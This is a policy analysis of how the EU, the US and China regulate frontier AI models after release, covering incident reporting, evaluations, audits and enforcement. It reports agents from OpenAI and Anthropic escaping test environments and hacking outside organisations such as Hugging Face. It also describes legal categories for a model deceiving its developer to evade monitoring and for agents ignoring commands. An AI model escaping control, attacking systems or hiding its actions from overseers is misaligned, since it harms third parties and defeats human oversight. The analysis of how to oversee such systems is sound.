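Article 55 of the Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, including by having testers deliberately try to make them misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks from developing, selling or using the models. They must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrections, to the AI Office "without undue delay". They must also protect the models and the machines they run on from attack.

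Because the article covers risks from use, a developer can't finish its assessment before release. If customers connect the model to industrial controls a year later, the developer has to consider that too. But the article doesn't specify how often to repeat the assessment, or how many days count as undue delay.

Independent experts drew up a voluntary code to fill in such details, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) devotes one chapter to safety and security. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Before a model goes on the market, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report, which describes the model and how the developer assessed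 and reduced its risks (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025).

After release, the developer must keep gathering information that could show that the model's risks are unacceptable after all. The Code suggests methods such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding faults, searches of public forums and known malware, and privacy-protecting analysis of logs. Developers already did much of this by choice. The Code adds a requirement to update the Model Report if the developer has reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds.

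New evidence of misuse or a new feature, such as payments in OpenAI's dots, could have this effect. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model is due within a month. If a risk has become unacceptable, the developer must respond, if necessary by restricting or withdrawing the model.

The Code also requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The second version matters because a filter can hide what the model can do. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who act in good faith and publish their findings. But the developer chooses the evaluators, using criteria it must publish, and only has to admit an "adequate" number. It also doesn't have to provide this access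 for a model it can show is about as safe as one it has already assessed.

### How quickly developers must report incidents

The Code's deadlines depend on what the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly:

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
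| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer must report a serious incident once it reasonably suspects that its model was the cause, without waiting for proof. It must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, notes that signatories must also look for incidents in the press, research papers and incident databases, and let other companies and users report them.

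Companies have longer to report a death than a cyberattack, presumably because it can take longer to find out whether a chatbot was involved in it, and because an attack may still be spreading.

The deadline runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack ended on 13 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the five-day limit applied, the first report was due by 25 July, twelve days after the attack ended. Better monitoring would have made the deadline earlier, so a developer that watches its models less closely gets more time to report.

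These reports go to authorities, which must protect trade secrets in them. The Code therefore doesn't resolve security specialists' complaint that Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 left out the traces other organisations needed.

### Developers who haven't signed

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories, according to the news site Arab48 (October 2026). Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

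A developer that doesn't sign the Code has the same legal duties, but must show the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means, according to *Article 55, EU AI Act*. The Commission warned in its 2025 guidelines that such developers may receive more requests for information and access, because the AI Office knows less about what they do. A developer that signs can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but only a European harmonised standard would create a legal presumption of compliance. When setting a fine, the Commission must take into account any commitments the developer made under a code.

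Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

### From a suspicion to a restriction

If a Polish software firm discovers that its coding agent, which uses a systemic-risk model, sometimes leaves a hidden password in customers' programs, it can alert the AI Office directly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a separate reporting channel for companies that build on models. The Act's panel of scientific experts can also send the office a formal alert.

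The AI Office would probably start by talking to the developer. The European Commission calls such technical dialogues its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough.

The next step is a request for documents or other information. The Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, what it wants, the deadline, and the possible fines, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. The developer might have to hand over its tests of the coding agent and any earlier complaints about hidden passwords.

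If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for access to the model's parameters, source code and hosting infrastructure, with at least as much access as the developer's own employees have. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the company can't watch the test and prepare its answers.

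The European Commission can then request three kinds of measures from the developer, according to its *Article 93* page. The developer may have to comply with a duty it has neglected, reduce a risk about which the evaluation raised serious and substantiated concern, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In the Polish case, the Commission could ask for a fix to the coding feature before considering a withdrawal. If the developer offers a satisfactory fix for a systemic risk during talks, the Commission can make the offer binding and end the matter.

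The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives false or incomplete information, denies access to a model or ignores a requested measure. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies to developers with turnover below €500 million, so one with €200 million could be fined up to 7.5% of its turnover.

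Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. It has five years from the breach to act. Each new step in an investigation restarts the period, normally up to a maximum of ten years.

The Commission can act much faster if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health. It can then order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs only an initial finding that the developer has broken the Act. The US Commerce Department didn't have to find any violation before it stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. The Commission must also give reasons for its decisions, and developers can challenge them in the EU's courts.

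A developer might challenge the interim power. It comes from the implementing regulation, which the Commission adopted under two articles of the Act about how to conduct evaluations and fining proceedings. Neither article mentions temporarily keeping a model off the market. If the Commission uses the power against a large developer, a court will probably have to decide whether a procedural regulation can create it.

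### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission sent its first requests for information in the last week of August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so the earlier date seems more likely.

According to Mondaq, there were two sets of requests. One asked about safety, security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market. The other asked about transparency and copyright, and went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks. The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Companies may ignore a "simple" request about some AI systems, but Article 91 obliges developers of general-purpose models to supply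 the information.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, at first declined to name the recipients. In October she told the German news agency dpa that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms (*Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic*, 2026). Two days later, Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies. If Mondaq has described the two sets correctly, many of those companies had answered questions about copyright, so the number is a poor guide to how many developers the Commission has asked about monitoring.

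The AI Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents during the summer. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Claude had broken into three outside organisations during security tests in which it mistakenly had real internet access. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews article, the AI Office had found that the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

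According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon in November that the companies do report incidents, but that the Commission lacks the full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. On 6 November it had therefore asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. If so, the Commission can't get the full picture by demanding faster reports, because developers can only report what their own monitoring has found.

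Both companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. At that point the Commission hadn't announced a fine, a compulsory evaluation or a restriction under these powers.

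If the Commission opened proceedings, the companies could argue that the attacks are exempt because they happened during tests, and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 supports the Commission's position because it includes risks from a model's development. The exemption would also be hard to invoke if customers could already use the model that escaped, though the companies have a stronger case if nobody outside the company had yet used it.

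### The delay for high-risk systems

The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software for lending or recruitment, and companies build some of these systems on frontier models. A bank that uses such a system to assess loan applications will have to monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months, and have a competent person oversee it. If the bank has reason to think the system is dangerous, it will have to stop using it and tell the supplier and the authorities. It will also have to report serious incidents to them.

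The bank was due to take on these duties on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The European Parliament adopted the text on 16 June, according to the Council of the European Union's *Position of the European Parliament adopted at first reading* (2026), and the National Law Review reports that it took effect on 27 July. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and recruitment, and 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Supporters of the delay argued that companies couldn't prepare properly while the technical standards were unfinished.

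The amending law didn't postpone incident reports on systemic-risk models, which come under a different article, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* points out. But the delay can still leave the model's developer less informed. Until December 2027, the AI Act doesn't require the bank to look for the pattern or tell anyone if its system begins rejecting reliable borrowers after a model update.

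*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, describes the Commission's view that early signs of an incident are often scattered and soon overwritten, so companies need to keep records before anything goes wrong. Other laws require banks to keep some of these records, but a recruitment agency may be subject to no such law.

### Does the Commission depend on developers for access?

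In the spring of 2026, European officials could test the most capable models only if the developers let them. OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May. By then the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos without getting access, while Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested the model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* concluded that EU regulators depended on companies to volunteer access.

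This was a fair description of May. The Act's duties had applied for nine months, but the Commission couldn't yet enforce them, and its spokesperson avoided saying whether it had formally asked for Mythos. Since August, a developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its turnover, and the implementing regulation bars developers from giving evaluators a version too restricted to test properly. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* welcomed the draft regulation for strengthening the EU's ability to scrutinise models.

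But the Commission still needs a reason to investigate. To find out what thousands of agents did in a given month, it relies on the developer's logs and on the developer having read them. The Commission must also protect anything it receives. In May, its spokesperson gave no details of how it would secure a model that could help attackers.

The Commission's power also depends on the developer wanting to sell in Europe. The Act covers models that a developer places on the EU market, so a company that offers a new model only to selected partners elsewhere may not have to give the Commission access to it, even if an attacker could use that model against a European hospital. A developer can also delay a European launch, though it would lose revenue and leave European defenders without the model. Bloomberg adds that formal proceedings could increase tension with the United States, whose president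 accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

The Commission therefore depends less on developers' goodwill than it did in May, at least for models on sale in the EU. If a developer now refused access to one of these models, the Commission could order it to provide access and fine it for refusing, but no known case has yet tested how quickly that would work.

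## What does the United States require after release?

The United States has no federal law comparable to the AI Act. Companies' binding duties after release come mainly from state laws, especially California's SB 53. Federal arrangements are mostly voluntary, but officials can also use export controls to stop a model, as the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed.

### California's safety frameworks

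The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, reduces that risk, uses outside assessors, and identifies and responds to incidents. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

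The law makes a developer's promises enforceable but largely lets the developer decide what to promise. A company with a vague framework therefore runs less risk of breaking it than one that commits to specific tests.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a substantially modified one. The report covers basic facts such as intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. Large developers set out in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. An update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users might not require a new report.

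### Which incidents must developers report?

SB 53 is mainly about catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision; or evading the control of its developer or user.

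The law then lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". The examples here are invented.

| Kind of incident | Would probably count | Would probably not count |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to the model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results | A thief uses the stolen model to disable hospital equipment, and a patient dies | A thief copies the parameters, and nobody is hurt |
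| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | An unsupervised agent's cyberattack causes $2 billion in damage | The attack causes $50 million in damage |
| Loss of control of the model causes death or injury | An agent ignores commands and turns off a factory's safety system, injuring a worker | The agent ignores commands and deletes the factory's records |
| The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | A model in ordinary use hides preparations for a large cyberattack from its developer | A model hides its actions in a test designed to provoke deception |

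Three of California's four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. The EU's Code of Practice is stricter, since signatories must report the theft of a model's parameters within five days even if nobody is hurt. They must also report a death to which their model contributed. In California, a suicide after long conversations with a chatbot would probably not count, because nobody had lost control of the chatbot. The GTG-1002 espionage campaign probably wouldn't have counted either, as no public account mentions injuries or damage close to $1 billion.

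Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates disaster response. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Because the 24-hour rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, a developer that sees a customer preparing a first attack may have no duty under SB 53 to warn anyone, though it can choose to.

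Members of the public can also report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but SB 53 doesn't require cloud hosts or operators to do so. The office may share reports with legislators, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the office will publish only anonymised totals, once a year from 2027. It has no duty to warn businesses that use the model, so an airline might never hear of a dangerous fault that the developer had reported.

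A large developer that fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited misleading statement or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation would be 0.005% of revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to large ones.

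SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. Large developers must give them an anonymous way to report internally and monthly updates on what the company has done about their report. These employees may be the only people able to tell the state about an incident their company has decided not to report.

### The Hugging Face case

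California said the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's deception category comes closest to covering the attack, because the agents had escaped from their test environment. That category exempts tests designed to provoke deception, but the exemption might not have protected OpenAI, since this test measured whether agents could exploit software flaws. However, SB 53 also requires that the model deceived its developer and that this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

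California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under older, more general laws. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He also says OpenAI misled the public about its oversight (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major developer has identified.

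The complaint says OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had told investigators of more than 80. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that the larger figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks and that no court has tested the allegations. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to disclose any of the incidents.

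Bonta wants each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company, to pay a $2,500 penalty for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, they would owe $400,000 in total, which is trivial for OpenAI. The injunction he wants could matter much more, because it could force OpenAI to change how it secures and monitors its agents.

No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December. Outsiders can't tell how many incidents developers have reported under it, because the reports are confidential and the first annual summary isn't due until 2027.

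### New York, Illinois and the rules for auditors

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report safety incidents. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Her office also announced a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

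Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits every year from 2028. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) calls it the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors. California's SB 53 only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

California passed two laws about AI auditors in 2026. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes SB 813 as a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess the safety of AI models and systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The state's November report recommends compulsory audits as a further step, so neither law appears to require developers to hire an auditor.

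Developers usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state's expert panel proposed that auditors be licensed and that the state consider having officials assign them to developers. Assigning auditors would weaken the commercial pressure, but the state would need enough experts to judge which auditors are competent.

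### What California may add in 2027

The November report proposes shortening the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and requiring developers to report more kinds of incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked in September for ways to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Developers would also have to show that they can shut down a model in an emergency. If a company refused to contain a dangerous system, state officials could order a shutdown, a power that SB 53 doesn't give them.

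OpenAI supports changing SB 53, at least in general terms. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that in August the company wanted the state to amend the law "to expand safeguards".

None of the November proposals is law. On 1 December Newsom said that he would issue an order the following week so agencies could begin preparing, and that four lawmakers had already drafted bills. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) reports that Chris Micheli, an expert on the state's legislature, expected lawmakers to take up AI regulation in January, when Becerra takes office.

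### Federal testing and voluntary commitments

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, deals mainly with access to models before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, officials had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for these models. Under it, developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The government hasn't published the framework.

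By its own terms, the order does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for new models. According to Mondaq, participation may still be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that declines could attract national security scrutiny and damage its reputation. The order on Fable 5, about ten days later, gave companies a reason to take that possibility seriously.

The 30-day window is over once a model is in general use. The published summaries of the order describe no duty to report incidents and no power to withdraw a model. The order directs the Treasury, working with the departments of Defense and Homeland Security, to help secure the deployment of frontier models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that the order focuses on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. A fault that led a chatbot to give dangerous medical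 advice would fall outside that focus.

Federal access to models after release comes from separate agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreed to let NIST test their major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does this work, and its staff can test a repaired safeguard or re-examine a model after an update. But unlike the EU's AI Office, the Center can't fine a developer that refuses access or order it to fix a fault.

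On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board. The auditor could check how a company monitors its released models. However, the accord is voluntary, and the government couldn't go to court if a company ignored the auditor's findings.

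The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has stronger legal powers. It can demand records and act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it could act against a company that falsely told customers it monitored its agents constantly. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. A company that promised and disclosed little would be harder to pursue, because the FTC's power works best against false claims.

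### Bills in Congress

The bill closest to SB 53 is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and covers risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Trahan has since begun to rewrite it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes.

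The AI Kill Switch Act, which would allow federal shutdown orders, was still in committee in late November. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November and have promised hearings on how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the new Congress to require incident reports and let the government halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

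### Should federal law override the states?

Congress can pass a law that displaces state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Congress has not yet passed such a law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

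The Trump administration then tried other ways to block state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, thinks neither the president nor the FTC has this power. The dispute is unresolved because Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one before a court ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department.

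The administration has also pressured lawmakers directly. In February the White House told Utah's Senate that a Republican bill similar to SB 53 was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without opposition, but it died in the Senate.

Supporters of a single federal rule argue that companies serving the whole country shouldn't have to follow 50 sets of requirements. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, warns that states may define AI products differently and that small firms may leave states where compliance is too hard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. It also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion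 through 2035, but that estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI.

The argument about small firms has little to do with SB 53, which covers only developers that train very large models. It is stronger for laws on chatbots or lending, which can affect any company that uses AI. For frontier developers, a better argument is that dangerous incidents cross state lines. If an agent running in Virginia attacked hospitals in Texas and Ohio, one federal office could combine the reports more easily than several states.

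Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks of this kind. But he argues that states have stepped in because Congress hasn't acted, and that they can try out different rules for Congress to learn from. He especially objects to the three-year freeze on state laws that a House draft proposed in June, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI." California's experience supports his objection, since SB 53 had been in force for less than nine months when Newsom ordered work on extending its list of reportable incidents.

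SB 53 could also let developers avoid duplicate incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may recognise a federal reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and a developer can then follow that rule instead. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it also violates SB 53, so California can still penalise it. This option isn't available yet, because Congress or a federal agency would first have to adopt such a rule.

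The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding substantive duties for developers on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's new version would make the federal rule a minimum, so states could keep more protective laws. It may be hard to decide which laws are more protective. For example, the federal law might require reports within 72 hours but only after a death, while a state law might allow 15 days but cover both deaths and every theft of a model's parameters. A court might reach a different result depending on whether it compared the two laws as a whole or clause by clause.

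Schruers expected some federal action in the next year but doubted it would be comprehensive. Fiefia and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, didn't expect a comprehensive law in that time either. Trump could also veto one. The Democrats' majorities, at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto if every member votes, so a bill he opposed would need substantial Republican support to become law.

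## What must a generative AI service do to keep running in China?

In China, the authorities normally have to accept a chatbot before a company can open it to the public. Neither the EU nor the United States requires this for chatbots in general. The company has further duties once the service is running.

Suppose a company in Hangzhou launches Xiaoyu, a chatbot that answers questions about cooking, repairs and family paperwork. At first it runs on a model rented from another Chinese developer. In the fifth month the company switches to a model of its own, and in the eighth it adds a character for lonely users to talk to in the evenings. In the tenth month two things go wrong. Xiaoyu meets all of these documents in its first year, though some of them are only guidance:

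| Document | Subject | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI services (August 2023) | Services that generate content for the public | Binding |
| Labelling measures, with standard GB 45438-2025 (September 2025) | Marks on AI-generated content | Binding |
| Measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents (November 2025) | Deadlines for telling the authorities | Binding |
| Measures on human-like interaction (July 2026) | Companions and other emotional services | Binding |
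| Standard GB/T 45654-2025 (November 2025) | Safety requirements and tests for generative AI services | Recommended, but companies follow it when they file |
| Emergency guide of the standards committee TC260 (September 2025) | Preparing for and responding to AI incidents | Guidance |
| Guidelines for government bodies (October 2025) | Public bodies' use of large models | Guidance |

### Filing and registration

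Xiaoyu's first version needs only a registration because it directly calls a model that someone has already filed. The local cyberspace office decides on the registration. Once the chatbot runs on the company's own model, it needs a filing. The company applies through the same office, but the filing is complete only when the national regulator accepts it, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice on recent filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

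Both procedures apply to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Under rules from 2018, these include forums, chat rooms, short-video services and any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing views. Companies generally assume that chatbots open to everyone are covered. A company whose tool only sharpens photographs has a stronger argument that the tool is exempt.

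A service that is already online must display the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number, either in a prominent place or on its product page. Xiaoyu's users can therefore find out whose model they are using, unlike the passenger in the airline example.

The company also has to file its algorithm with the national regulator. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call the combination a "dual filing" requirement. The algorithm filing describes the algorithm's type, its use in the service and the company's own assessment of it. If this information changes, the company has ten working days to update it under the 2022 rules on algorithms.

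Beijing officials reported in February 2026 that filing a model there took two months on average, after they began giving companies individual guidance (GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026)). If the Hangzhou company waits about as long, it must apply by the third month to switch models in the fifth.

The national regulator publishes running totals. The figures for December come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), those for June from Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and those for August from ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

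| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Registrations are growing faster than filings. Local offices registered 68 applications in May and June but 224 in September and October, while filings rose only from 120 to 133. More companies seem to be building on models that others have filed.

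ABC Color warns that the filing totals are not counts of models or companies. They are also a poor guide to how many services are running, because the regulator doesn't appear to subtract services that have closed. The 124 filings of July and August raised the total from 988 to exactly 1,112, and the next 133 raised it to exactly 1,245.

### What the company has to test

For a service like Xiaoyu, the Interim Measures require a safety assessment as well as the algorithm filing. The details are in a national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which covers the training data, the model and the safeguards around it.

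The standard grew out of a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024, which listed 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The others are discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for uses such as medicine. The 2024 document set these pass marks for the model's answers:

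- Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- They draw at least 300 questions that the model should refuse. It must refuse at least 95% of them.
- They draw at least 300 questions that sound sensitive but deserve an answer, for example on Chinese history, religion or gender. The model may refuse at most 5%.

The third test exists because a model could pass the second by refusing everything. A model can pass all three and still fail often, since a 90% pass mark allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. If Xiaoyu received 5,000 equally difficult questions a day, it could give 500 unacceptable answers a day at that rate. The real number would be much lower because most people ask about soup, but checks during use are still necessary.

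It is also unclear how strictly officials apply the standard. Its tougher provisions include a restriction on training on copyrighted works without permission. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published an English translation of the standard, doubts that these provisions can be enforced when Chinese developers compete so hard and replace their models so quickly.

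### Duties while the service runs

In the sixth month, a user gets Xiaoyu to write an official-looking notice saying that a city's tap water is poisoned, and posts it online. The Interim Measures, available in English as Sidley's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023), make the company responsible for the notice as a producer of online content, even though a user asked for it.

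Once the company discovers the notice, it must promptly stop Xiaoyu from generating or transmitting such content, remove what it can, correct the fault by retraining the model or similar measures, and report to the authorities. If the user was breaking the law, the company must also warn them or restrict, suspend or close their account, then keep records of the case and report it.

The Measures set no deadline for retraining, though a draft from April 2023 had allowed three months. Omitting the deadline is more realistic, because a developer may not be able to predict when a model will reliably stop giving a certain kind of answer. It also makes it harder to tell when a company has taken too long. In practice, the company would probably block the request with a filter the same day and retrain later.

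The duty to report is much broader than under California's SB 53. A Californian developer reports mainly when somebody has been hurt or a catastrophe has become more likely, whereas the Hangzhou company has to report illegal content even if nobody believed it. Illegal content includes political speech that would be lawful in California, so the same classifiers, logs and reports that help the company stop a false alarm about drinking water also help it suppress criticism of the government. Because the company is responsible for what its model writes, it has good reason to block too much. The 5% limit on wrongful refusals discourages this, but only for the questions in the test.

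Other duties resemble what Western developers do by choice. The company must offer an easy way to complain, publish how it handles complaints and how long that takes, and tell people the result. It must protect what users type and may not unlawfully keep material that identifies them. But it must also keep records of violations, and China's Cybersecurity Law requires it to keep network logs for at least six months. The company therefore has to separate the records it needs for an investigation from those it should delete, much as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

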